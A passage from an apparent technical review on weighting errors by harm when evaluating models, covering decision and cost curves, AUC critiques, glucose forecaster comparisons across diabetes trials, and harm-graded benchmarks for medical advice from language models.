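$$20 + w = 8 + 3w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{20 - 8}{3 - 1} = 6$$

Model B is better if a severe error counts for less than 6 minor ones, and model A is better if it counts for more. One expert may put the figure at 20 and another at 500, but both should choose A. Their disagreement would matter only if one of them put it below 6. Reporting the weight at which the two models tie can therefore make most arguments about the weight unnecessary.

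But the crossing point is uncertain because it depends on a handful of severe errors. One more severe error by B would move it to 4, and one more by A would move it to 12. If A had made three severe errors, B would be better at any weight. An evaluator should report a range for the crossing point, and with counts this small the range will be wide.

With three levels of severity, the models tie along a line instead of at a single crossing point. If A also made two more moderate errors than B, and a moderate error counts as $m$, the totals are equal at $w = 6 + m$. A is then better only if a severe error counts for more than a moderate error plus six minor ones.

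### Decision curves

When a model's output leads to a yes-or-no decision, the relative weight of a miss and a false alarm corresponds to a decision threshold. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed comparing models at every reasonable threshold instead of arguing for one. Their measure is net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit}(t) = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

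Here $n$ is the number of patients, $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of patients the model flags who do and don't have the disease, and $t$ is the threshold. At a threshold of 10 percent, $t/(1-t)$ is 1/9, so nine false alarms offset the benefit of finding one case. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. It also shows the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one, since a model that can't beat both isn't worth using.

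In a prostate cancer example from Vickers and colleagues, 10 percent of men with a suspicious blood test have a dangerous cancer. A further test detects 40 percent of these cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other men. Among 100 men, it finds 4 of the 10 cancers and causes 9 needless biopsies.

| Threshold | Needless biopsies worth one cancer found | Biopsy everyone | Use the test | Biopsy no one |
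|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.125 | 0.018 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.030 is as good as finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Using the test is better than biopsying every man once the threshold exceeds 6.9 percent, so a patient who would accept more than about 13 needless biopsies to find one cancer should skip the test and have the biopsy.

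Vickers and colleagues end their curve at a risk of 20 percent because they think any reasonable patient would agree to a biopsy at that risk. They recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences. Experts then have to agree only on the ends of the range, but if a model is best in just half of it, they still have to choose between models.

### Cost curves

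The right model can also change because the disease becomes more or less common. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, combined frequency and costs on a single axis. If $p$ is the frequency of the event, and $c_{FN}$ and $c_{FP}$ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, then

$$x = \frac{p\,c_{FN}}{p\,c_{FN} + (1-p)\,c_{FP}}, \qquad \text{normalized cost} = x\cdot FNR + (1-x)\cdot FPR$$

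$FNR$ is the share of events that the model misses, and $FPR$ is the share of other cases where it raises a false alarm. The normalized cost is 0 for a model that is always right and 1 for one that is always wrong. With a fixed threshold, each model plots as a straight line from its false alarm rate at $x = 0$ to its miss rate at $x = 1$, so the evaluator can read off the chart where two models' lines cross.

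On a dataset of Japanese credit applications, the line for a decision tree crossed the line for a much simpler rule at $x = 0.445$. The tree was better below that value and the simple rule was better above it. Suppose the lines for two glucose alarms crossed at the same point, and everyone agreed that a missed low was ten times as bad as a false alarm. Then $x$ would be 0.29 for patients who are low 4 percent of the time and 0.53 for patients who are low 10 percent of the time. The two groups would need different alarms even though the weights are the same.

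Drummond and Holte also approximately repeated part of a 1999 experiment that had compared training methods at cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. With one of the methods, the decision trees beat the trivial rules of labeling everything positive or everything negative only when $x$ was between 0.28 and 0.75. Ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 lay outside that range, so at those costs the experiment had compared models that were no better than a trivial rule. Readers can't see this in a table of average costs unless the table includes the trivial rules.

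### Murphy diagrams and dominance

Net benefit and cost curves apply to yes-or-no outcomes. For numerical forecasts, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, found a similar way to separate a score into the decisions behind it. They proved that squared error, and every other score that rewards a forecaster for reporting the mean, is a weighted average of elementary scores. There is one elementary score for each action threshold $\theta$:

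$$S_\theta(\hat{y}, y) = \begin{cases} |y - \theta| & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between } \hat{y} \text{ and } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the forecast $\hat{y}$ and the outcome $y$ are on the same side of the threshold, the user does the right thing and the loss is zero. If they are on opposite sides, the loss is the distance from the threshold to $y$.

When the true glucose value is again 60 mg/dL, a forecast of 80 incurs a penalty of 10 for someone who eats sugar below 70, and a forecast of 40 incurs the same penalty for someone who calls for emergency help below 50. In each case, the other forecast incurs no penalty. Adding up the penalties over all thresholds gives 200 for each forecast, half its squared error of 400. Squared error treats the two forecasts alike because it gives every threshold the same weight, including thresholds at which nobody does anything.

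A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against $\theta$. An evaluator of glucose forecasts can look at the curves near 70 and 180 and ignore the rest. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first dominates, meaning it does at least as well under every score that rewards forecasting the mean, though it could still do worse on an error grid.

If one forecaster dominates another, there is no need to argue about weights, but dominance is rare, as *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) notes. When two forecasters both use their information perfectly, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one will dominate. Real forecasters don't use their information perfectly, and each often knows things the other doesn't.

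An ordered harm scale is sometimes enough to compare models on graded errors. The evaluator counts each model's errors at or above each level of severity. A model that has no more errors than the other at every level is at least as good under any weights that rise with severity. For example, a model with 12 minor errors and 1 severe error is better than one with 8 minor errors and 6 severe ones, because it has fewer severe errors and fewer errors in total (13 against 14). This test can't rank A and B because A has fewer severe errors but more errors overall. An evaluator can run it before anyone spends time eliciting weights.

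### Hand's objection to the area under the ROC curve

Many evaluators report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, so that they don't have to choose a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of events that a model detects against its false alarm rate at every threshold. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen event higher than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

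The statistician David Hand has raised two objections to this. In a 1999 paper with Niall Adams, which Drummond and Holte quote, Hand pointed out that if two ROC curves cross, each model is better for some costs. If the evaluator knows which side of the crossing the real costs fall on, a summary that includes the other side is worthless.

Hand's 2009 objection goes deeper. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state it as a formula for calibrated models:

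$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \frac{1}{2\pi(1-\pi)}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is the frequency of the event, $s$ is the model's score for a case, and $R(s)$ is the average loss from using the model with its threshold set at $s$, where a false alarm has weight $s$ and a miss has weight $1-s$. The expectation is taken over the model's own scores, so thresholds close to many of those scores count more. If one model gives most patients scores near 2 percent, its AUC mainly reflects a threshold at which a miss counts 49 times as much as a false alarm. For a model that gives most patients scores near 20 percent, a miss counts only four times as much. Comparing the two AUCs therefore means judging the models by different weights, which depend on the model and not on the patients.

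Hand's remedy was to fix a distribution of cost ratios beforehand and use it for every model. The main reply was that AUC doesn't have to be read as an average over costs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derived AUC from other assumptions, including that the user wants to flag a certain fraction of cases and every fraction is equally likely. This distribution of fractions is the same for every model, so the inconsistency disappears.

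The reply works for rationing. A hospital with a limited and varying number of intensive care beds needs to know which patients should come first, and *A Consequentialist Critique* recommends AUC for such cases. But in most medical decisions, patients don't compete for a quota. Whether one woman should take tamoxifen, for example, doesn't depend on how many others take it. AUC also doesn't measure calibration, as Vickers and colleagues show by dividing every predicted risk by ten. The order of the patients and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40 percent risk of cancer is told that his risk is 4 percent and declines the biopsy.

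### Averaging over a plausible range

Few evaluators use the alternatives. *A Consequentialist Critique* used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At the two general conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. At the health conference, AUC was the most common choice. Fewer than 15 percent of papers used proper scoring rules such as the Brier score.

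One reason doctors have resisted the Brier score is that it includes thresholds no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues remove these thresholds. If all reasonable thresholds lie between $a$ and $b$, a predicted risk above $b$ leads to treatment at every one of them, and it makes no difference how far above $b$ the prediction is. The evaluator can therefore replace it with $b$, and replace any prediction below $a$ with $a$. Writing $\mathrm{clip}$ for this replacement, $q$ for the predicted risk and $y$ for the outcome (0 or 1), the bounded Brier score is

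$$\frac{1}{b-a}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(y - \mathrm{clip}(q)\bigr)^2 - \bigl(y - \mathrm{clip}(y)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The second term removes the penalty that clipping would impose even on a perfect forecast. The result is twice the average loss for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from $a$ to $b$.

Flores and colleagues applied the score to four models of breast cancer risk, using a range of 1.66 to 3 percent to cover the competing tamoxifen guidelines. Two of the models were logistic regressions, a standard statistical model, one with breast density as an input and one without. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and one of these was trained with an internal threshold of 2 percent.

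| Model | AUC | Brier score | Bounded Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The last model has by far the worst Brier score, but within the range that matters to doctors its score is 18 percent better than the others'. Moderate changes to the ends of the range didn't affect this result. This rank reversal on medical data comes from the choice of costs alone. All the models are still weak, since an AUC of about 0.6 is not much better than chance.

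*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* keeps the cost ratio fixed and varies the frequency of the disease instead. The evaluator states the lowest and highest plausible frequencies, and the score is the average net benefit over that range, with frequencies weighted evenly on a log-odds scale. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, frequencies below 1 in 1,000 get about half the weight.

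Flores and colleagues illustrate the approach with predictions of death in hospital. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but accuracy averaged over a range of death rates was lower. The predictions separated higher-risk from lower-risk African American patients well, but the stated probabilities were badly off, which AUC doesn't measure. African American patients made up only about a tenth of the data, and about a tenth of all patients died, so Flores and colleagues don't generalize from the result.

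*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that net benefit and the cost behind the Brier score can favor different models when averaged over thresholds, although they always favor the same model at any single threshold. They can disagree because a threshold fixes only the ratio between the costs of a miss and a false alarm, not their size. Net benefit treats a miss as equally bad at every threshold, while the Brier score keeps the sum of the two costs constant. A difference of $\Delta$ in net benefit at threshold $t$ therefore becomes a difference of $2(1-t)\Delta$ on the Brier scale.

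Suppose model X's net benefit is 0.010 higher than model Y's at a threshold of 10 percent and 0.012 lower at 50 percent. Averaging net benefit over the two thresholds favors Y. On the Brier scale, X leads by 0.018 at 10 percent and trails by 0.012 at 50 percent, so averaging favors X.

Millard and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to ask why the thresholds differ. Older men may need a higher threshold for a prostate biopsy because they have fewer years to gain from finding a cancer and a higher risk of complications. A miss then does less harm and a false alarm does more. This is closer to the Brier score's assumption that the two harms add up to a constant total, though nothing guarantees that they do. For osteoporosis, teriparatide has a higher threshold than the cheaper bisphosphonates. Net benefit's assumption holds in this case only if teriparatide's greater effectiveness exactly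 offsets its higher price.

This matters more when the range is wider. Between 1.66 and 3 percent, the factor $1-t$ changes by less than 1.5 percent, so both averages will almost always favor the same breast cancer model. Between 5 and 50 percent, it falls by nearly half, so an evaluator who averages over that range has to justify both the range and the assumption.

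## What error grids change in comparisons of glucose forecasters

Several research groups have scored the same glucose forecasters by both RMSE and an error grid. The two measures sometimes rank different models first, but the differences are small and are based on few patients. Much larger differences appear when an evaluator counts the episodes of low glucose that a forecaster fails to predict, or uses its forecasts to choose insulin doses.

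### RMSE and the unsafe fraction in three trials

Namazi and Shakeri made the most thorough comparison, using records from three trials in type 1 diabetes. DCLP3 had 112 participants aged 14 and over, DCLP5 had 101 children aged 6 to 13, and PEDAP had 102 children aged 2 to 6. In each cohort, Namazi and Shakeri trained the forecasters on about 70 percent of the patients and tested them on another 20 percent. No test patient appeared in the training data, so the results show how well a forecaster would work for a new user.

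They compared six main forecasters. ARIMAX is a classical statistical model and DLinear is a simple linear one. The GRU, iTransformer and PatchMLP are neural networks, and Glimmer\* is PatchMLP trained with a different loss. The table gives each forecaster's RMSE in mg/dL for forecasts 30 minutes ahead and its unsafe fraction, which is the share of forecasts in zones C to E of the Parkes grid.

| Forecaster | DCLP3 RMSE | DCLP3 unsafe | DCLP5 RMSE | DCLP5 unsafe | PEDAP RMSE | PEDAP unsafe |
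|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 15.1 | 0.10% | 25.4 | 0.75% | 24.6 | 0.87% |
| DLinear | 13.5 | 0.08% | 24.2 | 0.81% | 22.7 | 0.63% |
| GRU | 13.4 | 0.11% | 21.8 | 0.85% | 20.1 | 0.63% |
| iTransformer | 13.5 | 0.08% | 22.2 | 0.73% | 20.3 | 0.66% |
| PatchMLP | 14.6 | 0.09% | 21.6 | 0.72% | 20.3 | 0.55% |
| Glimmer\* | 14.4 | 0.06% | 23.4 | 0.92% | 21.6 | 0.64% |

On DCLP3, the GRU has the lowest RMSE but the highest unsafe fraction. Glimmer\* has the lowest unsafe fraction, with an RMSE 1 mg/dL higher than the GRU's. On PEDAP, the GRU again has the lowest RMSE, but PatchMLP has the lowest unsafe fraction. On DCLP5, PatchMLP has the lowest RMSE and the lowest unsafe fraction. For forecasts 60 minutes ahead, the best model also depends on the measure on DCLP3 and PEDAP, but not on DCLP5.

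The reversal on DCLP3 at 30 minutes is less certain than it looks. The 95 percent intervals for RMSE overlap (12.5 to 14.3 for the GRU and 13.6 to 15.1 for Glimmer\*), and those for the unsafe fraction meet at 0.08 percent (0.08 to 0.16 percent for the GRU and 0.05 to 0.08 percent for Glimmer\*). The evidence is stronger at 60 minutes, where iTransformer has the lowest RMSE (23.5, against 25.7 for Glimmer\*) but more unsafe forecasts (0.76 percent, against 0.45 percent). At that horizon, the intervals for the unsafe fraction are clearly separated.

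One model could be better than the other even though their intervals overlap, because both forecast glucose for the same patients. If Glimmer\* did slightly better on nearly every patient, the difference would be real, but variation between patients could still make the separate intervals wide enough to overlap. An interval for the difference between the models would test for such a difference directly.

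The unsafe fraction depends on very few forecasts. For a patient who gets a forecast every five minutes, 0.11 percent is about one unsafe forecast every three days, and 0.06 percent about one every six. Unsafe forecasts also tend to come in runs, because a model that misses a sharp fall at 2:00 will probably still miss it at 2:05. With only about 20 test patients in each cohort, one or two unusual patients could shift the result considerably.

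The safest model in one cohort may not be the safest in another. Glimmer\* has the lowest unsafe fraction on DCLP3, which covers teenagers and adults, and the highest on DCLP5, which covers schoolchildren. On DCLP5 it does slightly worse than a rule that repeats the last reading (0.88 percent). By this measure, choosing it for schoolchildren because of its DCLP3 grid results would have been a mistake.

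### A larger benchmark without a reversal

Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *MetaboNet-Bench*, found no such disagreement. They used the public part of MetaboNet, a collection of 13 datasets with 1,895 people with type 1 diabetes, and kept the insulin pump users whose records included carbohydrates. They scored eight forecasters using the DTS grid, RMSE and MARD.

For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, RMSE, MARD and the share in zone A ranked all eight forecasters in the same order. The unsafe fraction did too, apart from a tie for first place. GluForecast, a transformer that the researchers built for the benchmark, had an RMSE of 19.95 and an unsafe fraction of 0.53 percent. Linear extrapolation, which extends the trend of the last 15 minutes, came last, with an RMSE of 30.60 and an unsafe fraction of 2.59 percent.

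One reason for the agreement is that the eight models differ widely in quality. A forecaster whose errors are 50 percent larger will usually make more errors of every kind. Reversals are more likely between models with similar RMSEs, such as the six on DCLP3, but chance can also change the order of such models most easily. The grid still adds some information. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, had nearly the same RMSE as the neural network Gluformer (22.03 against 21.97) but made 28 percent more unsafe forecasts.

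Jeffries and colleagues also calculated RMSE separately for different ranges of true glucose. Linear extrapolation, the worst model overall, was the best in the lowest range at horizons of up to 30 minutes. They take this as a sign that trained models may not generalize well to lows. Selecting cases by true glucose may partly explain the result. When glucose is falling, linear extrapolation predicts that it will keep falling. That prediction is very accurate when a low follows, and the many cases in which glucose levels off instead are left out because they aren't in the low range. A rule that always forecast 55 mg/dL would also score well on true lows. An evaluator who looks only at cases that ended low should therefore count false alarms as well.

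Public contests could provide more evidence. The Diabetes Technology Society took entries for a Glucose Prediction Challenge until October 5, 2026, but no ranking seems to have been published as of early December. MetaboNet runs a leaderboard for forecasts 15 to 120 minutes ahead. It publishes the correct answers so that entrants can check their scores, and lets them resubmit every minute. Since entrants can tune a model to the test data, a narrow lead would be weak evidence of a better model.

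### Missed lows

The unsafe fraction can miss a serious weakness because an error grid rates one forecast at a time, whereas a patient needs at least one warning before each low. Namazi and Shakeri therefore measured recall, the share of lows that the forecaster predicted. They defined a low as glucose under 70 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes, and counted it as detected if an alarm sounded in the 30 minutes before the low began. After each alarm, the system stayed silent for 30 minutes so that it couldn't improve its score with repeated alarms.

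| Forecaster | DCLP3 recall | False alarms per day | DCLP5 recall | False alarms per day | PEDAP recall | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 97% | 0.81 | 61% | 1.52 | 5% | 1.35 |
| DLinear | 98% | 1.01 | 37% | 1.52 | 54% | 1.71 |
| GRU | 70% | 0.78 | 28% | 1.43 | 52% | 1.42 |
| iTransformer | 90% | 1.42 | 82% | 1.87 | 68% | 1.64 |
| PatchMLP | 91% | 0.70 | 84% | 1.69 | 93% | 2.38 |
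| Glimmer\* | 99% | 1.71 | 91% | 2.11 | 87% | 1.86 |

The forecasters differ far more in how well they detect lows than in RMSE or the unsafe fraction. On DCLP3, the GRU and DLinear differ by only 0.1 mg/dL in RMSE, but the GRU misses 30 percent of lows and DLinear misses 2 percent. DLinear raises one more false alarm than the GRU about every four days, which most patients would probably accept. On DCLP5, Glimmer\* detects the most lows but has the highest unsafe fraction, so ranking the forecasters by the grid would place it last.

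Glimmer\* also gives more false alarms than PatchMLP on DCLP5, so the choice depends on how a patient weighs the two errors. All the false alarm rates in the table are below Namazi and Shakeri's limit of three a day. Even when a model detects a low, its warning may come too late to be useful, because sugar takes time to work. On DCLP3, the GRU's median warning came 5.3 minutes before the low, compared with 14.2 minutes for Glimmer\*.

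The most extreme case is the GRU on DCLP5 at 60 minutes. Its RMSE was 32.6 mg/dL, almost the same as PatchMLP's 32.5, but PatchMLP predicted 87 percent of lows, while the GRU's recall rounded to zero. The unsafe fractions on the Parkes grid were 2.65 and 2.22 percent, with overlapping intervals, so they barely showed that the GRU was useless as a low-glucose alarm.

The grid's borders help to explain this. When glucose falls to 60, the Parkes grid for type 1 diabetes puts a forecast of 80 in zone A and doesn't count the error as unsafe until the forecast passes about 95. A model can therefore miss many ordinary lows without making a forecast that the grid classes as unsafe. The Clarke grid would put the same forecast of 80 in zone D, so whether an evaluator detects a poor alarm depends partly on which grid they use.

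RMSE has a different problem, which *Blood Glucose Prediction Algorithms Require Clinically Relevant Performance Criteria Beyond Accuracy* (Wolff, Schaathun and colleagues, 2025) examines. Most glucose readings are in the target range, so a model can get a low RMSE by predicting values in that range nearly all the time. Squared error also rewards predicting the mean, so a model's forecasts stay closer to the middle as it forecasts further ahead and becomes less certain.

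Wolff and colleagues compared five prediction methods on OhioT1DM, a widely used dataset: a rule that repeats the last reading, three kinds of regression and a model based on physiology. The data-driven method with the lowest RMSE was poor at predicting highs and lows. A regression trained with a loss that emphasizes clinically critical values predicted the highs and lows better.

Wolff and colleagues proposed a composite score that combines RMSE, how early a forecast anticipates changes in glucose, and how well it predicts highs and lows. This score makes a model that misses lows harder to recommend, but someone must still decide how much each part counts. They also identified the models that no other model beat on every criterion, which narrows the choice without setting those weights.

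*Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* reports a similar pattern for ten models in a study of 25 patients. With heart rate among the inputs, all ten had between 95.5 and 96.8 percent of their 30-minute forecasts in zone A of the DTS grid, but their sensitivity to low glucose ranged from 77 to 94 percent. Ridge regression had the smallest share in zone A and tied for the highest sensitivity.

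Ridge regression probably did well because it was one of the models with an uncertainty estimate, which can prompt an alert even when the forecast is above 70. But its alerts were less precise than those of the best neural network. Each patient's earlier data were in the training set, so the study doesn't show how well the models would do for new patients.

### Lows after an insulin dose

In all three cohorts, recall drops sharply in the hour after a bolus, when a missed warning is most dangerous. Namazi and Shakeri report two different sets of figures for this hour, both at a 30-minute horizon. The best recall by any model was 50 percent on DCLP3, 44 percent on DCLP5 and 32 percent on PEDAP in the main results, but 64, 71 and 72 percent in the appendix.

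The best model also differs between the two versions. ARIMAX leads on DCLP3 and DCLP5 in the main results, while Glimmer\* leads on both in the appendix. Even the more favorable figures are worrying, because the best models missed between 28 and 36 percent of lows after a bolus, compared with between 1 and 9 percent overall.

Applying the error grid only to forecasts after a bolus would have given little cause for concern. PatchMLP's unsafe fraction on PEDAP rises from 0.55 to 0.80 percent, so more than 99 percent of its forecasts are still in zones A and B. But according to the appendix figures, the share of lows it misses rises from 7 to 28 percent.

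### Choosing a dose

A forecaster can also help decide how much insulin to take. A program could predict what would happen after each possible dose and recommend the best one. This requires a model to predict the effect of a dose that nobody has given.

Real records can't show what would have happened under a different insulin dose, so Namazi and Shakeri used the UVA/Padova simulator, a computer model of type 1 diabetes that the FDA accepts. They retrained the forecasters on simulated patients whose insulin came from an automatic controller. They then took simulated patients left out of the training data and ran the same two hours repeatedly for each, changing the insulin but not the meals.

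For the dosing test, each forecaster could choose among nine boluses, from nothing to twice the patient's average. The cost of a dose $a$ was the average risk over the two hours that followed:

$$J(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{risk}\bigl(g_{t+k}(a)\bigr)$$

Here $g_{t+k}(a)$ is the patient's glucose $k$ readings after the dose, $T$ is the number of readings, and $\text{risk}$ is the formula introduced earlier, which gives about the same value at 60 and 210 mg/dL. The risk is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and rises faster below that level than above it. It is just under 8 at both ends of the target range, 70 and 180, and about 100 at 20 and 600.

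The forecaster calculates $J$ from its own predictions and picks the dose $\hat{a}$ with the lowest predicted cost. The simulator shows which dose $a^*$ was really the best. Regret is the extra cost of following the forecaster:

$$\text{regret} = J(\hat{a}) - J(a^*)$$

Both costs in this formula come from the simulator, so a forecaster can't lower its regret by predicting that its choice will turn out well.

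Namazi and Shakeri also tested whether each forecaster could predict if a change in insulin would raise or lower glucose two hours later. They changed either the basal insulin (the steady background supply from a pump) or the size or timing of a bolus.

| Forecaster | Right direction, basal | Right direction, bolus | Best dose chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 43% | 78% | 68% | 0.18 |
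| GRU | 2% | 14% | 31% | 0.47 |
| iTransformer | 2% | 15% | 9% | 0.69 |
| Glimmer\* | 2% | 31% | 11% | 0.67 |

Picking one of nine doses at random would find the best one 11 percent of the time, so iTransformer and Glimmer\* did no better than chance. ARIMAX had by far the lowest regret, and its interval, 0.10 to 0.26, doesn't overlap any of the others. But ARIMAX had the highest RMSE of the six forecasters in all three cohorts at 30 minutes, so this rank reversal is much larger than the one between RMSE and the grid.

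The neural networks nearly always predicted, wrongly, that more basal insulin would raise glucose. Namazi and Shakeri think this is probably because the controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so large doses and high glucose appear together in the training data. A network can use a large dose as a sign of high glucose, which helps it forecast as long as the controller behaves the same way. But a program that relied on this pattern to choose doses could withhold insulin from someone with high glucose and recommend a large dose to someone whose glucose is already close to too low.

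An error grid applied to ordinary forecasts can't reveal this mistake, because the only reference value is the glucose that followed the dose the patient received. Suppose a patient takes 2 units of insulin and their glucose reaches 150 mg/dL. Two forecasters both predicted 150, which puts them in zone A. For a dose of 4 units, one would have predicted 120 and the other 180. The second is wrong to predict higher glucose after more insulin, but no reading in the patient's records shows this error.

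A model that forecasts glucose badly can also still be useful for comparing doses. When Namazi and Shakeri changed the boluses, ARIMAX had an RMSE of 60.0 mg/dL for the glucose values, against 17.6 for iTransformer. For the effect of the change, ARIMAX's RMSE was 7.7 and iTransformer's was 15.4. If a model predicts 50 mg/dL too much under both doses, the errors cancel when it compares them. The errors still affect the risk it calculates for each dose, so estimating the effect correctly doesn't guarantee a good choice.

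ARIMAX isn't a safe guide to dosing either. It got the direction of basal changes right less than half the time. Namazi and Shakeri suspect that its success in choosing doses partly reflects the list of options and the cost formula. If the best choice were usually no bolus, for example, a rule that always recommended none would also score well. Comparing the forecasters with the best fixed dose would show how much of ARIMAX's advantage comes from forecasting.

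The regrets are also small on the risk scale. A regret of 0.67 is roughly the difference between keeping glucose at 184 and at 180 for two hours. But this is an average, which could include a few dangerous doses among many harmless ones. The test also stops after two hours, so the regret doesn't include any low the insulin causes later.

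## Grading medical advice from language models by potential harm

A glucose forecast is a single number, so an evaluator can plot it against the true value and look up the risk. Medical advice written in ordinary language can't be plotted this way. For example, a reply to a doctor's question may recommend two blood tests, a drug and a follow-up visit, but leave out a scan that the patient needs. Evaluators therefore list the actions that someone might recommend in that case, and experts rate whether each action is appropriate and how much harm could result from taking it or leaving it out.

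### A list of actions instead of a chart

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind, which they revised in 2026. They started with 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. After filtering and review, they kept 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Every specialist who reviewed a case had to approve it.

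To see what a model might recommend, the researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad suggestions in each case. They merged the resulting 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct options, or about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each option from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

| Rating | What the physicians think | What counts as an error | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
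| 9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Severe |
| 8 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither | None |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Mild |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Moderate |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Severe |

Leaving out an appropriate action is an error of omission, and recommending an inappropriate one is an error of commission. For a simple urinary tract infection, a urine test and a standard antibiotic are appropriate, while opioids and an emergency room visit are not. The visit would be essential if the infection had spread to the patient's blood. The rating of an action therefore depends on the case, much as the risk of a glucose reading depends on the true glucose level.

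An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops to the next level. If each physician independently had an 80 percent chance of rating a truly severe error as severe, all three would do so only 51 percent of the time.

The list also has a gap, because a recommendation that matches nothing on it receives no penalty. Asking the eight models for bad suggestions narrows the gap, but a model could still give dangerous advice that nobody thought to list.

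### From ratings to a score

One language model breaks each answer into separate actions and matches them to the list, and a second model checks the result. On 1,410 actions that physicians had also labeled, agreement between this automated method and the physicians was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the physicians was 0.78.

Wu and colleagues then give mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24, and uncertain ones a third. The score combines two fractions:

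$$P = \frac{\text{weight of appropriate actions recommended}}{\text{weight of all listed actions recommended}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{weight of appropriate actions recommended}}{\text{weight of all appropriate actions}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, falls when a model recommends something it shouldn't, and recall, $R$, falls when it leaves something out. An action the answer only partly covers gets half credit.

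Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, with severity weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1. One answer leaves out a mild action, with a weight of 1, and another leaves out the severe one, with a weight of 24. Each covers three of the four actions, so with equal weights both have a recall of 75 percent. With the severity weights, the first has a recall of 33/34, or 97 percent, and the second 10/34, or 29 percent. Wu and colleagues would score the second answer zero, because they give no credit for a case in which the model makes a severe error.

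This score isn't an expected cost, because recall is a share of what the case required, so the same omission counts for more when less was at stake. Leaving out a moderate action lowers recall by 25 percentage points if the case also required one severe action, but by 80 points if it also required two mild ones.

Scoring severe errors as zero doesn't guarantee that the safer model ranks first. A model that scores 0.90 on 92 cases and zero on 8 averages 0.83, while a model that scores 0.80 on every case, with no severe errors, averages 0.80. Anyone choosing between them needs to see the severe error rate as well as the average score.

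### What models leave out

Wu and colleagues tested 47 language models and focused on 28 recent ones. The worst of the 28 made an error with the potential for severe harm in 22.6 percent of cases, and the best models made about a third as many such errors. More than 80 percent of severe errors were omissions. As a baseline, they scored a plan that reassured the patient and took no other action, and it was more harmful than any model's advice.

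An evaluator who looked only for wrong recommendations would find no errors in a plan that recommends nothing. Once omissions count, the plan has zero recall and ranks last under any set of weights.

The share of omissions depends partly on how the program treats steps that an answer doesn't mention. A doctor who reads "start the usual antibiotic for a urinary infection" may assume that a urine test is included, but the program may count the test as missing. Longer answers also cover more of the list. To stop models from raising their scores by mentioning everything, Wu and colleagues reduce the recall of any answer longer than 1,573 characters, the length of the longest expert reference.

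Omissions are also the more common error when models write notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarize 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, each under 18 set-ups. Fifty doctors then compared the 450 notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

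| Error | Number | Rate | Major errors | Share that were major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (a statement the transcript doesn't support) | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 84 | 44% |
| Omission (relevant information missing from the note) | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 286 | 17% |

The two rates aren't directly comparable because the transcripts have almost four times as many sentences as the notes, so the counts are more useful. Omissions make up 90 percent of all errors but 77 percent of major ones, because hallucinations are more likely to be major. Weighting errors by severity therefore narrows the difference, but omissions would still have the larger total no matter how heavily major errors were weighted.

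Separating major from minor errors also helped Asgari and colleagues choose between prompts. One revised prompt cut major hallucinations in 25 notes from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. But having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47.

### Points, penalties and contraindications

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses a separate marking scheme for each of its 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good answer shouldn't contain. The score for an answer is

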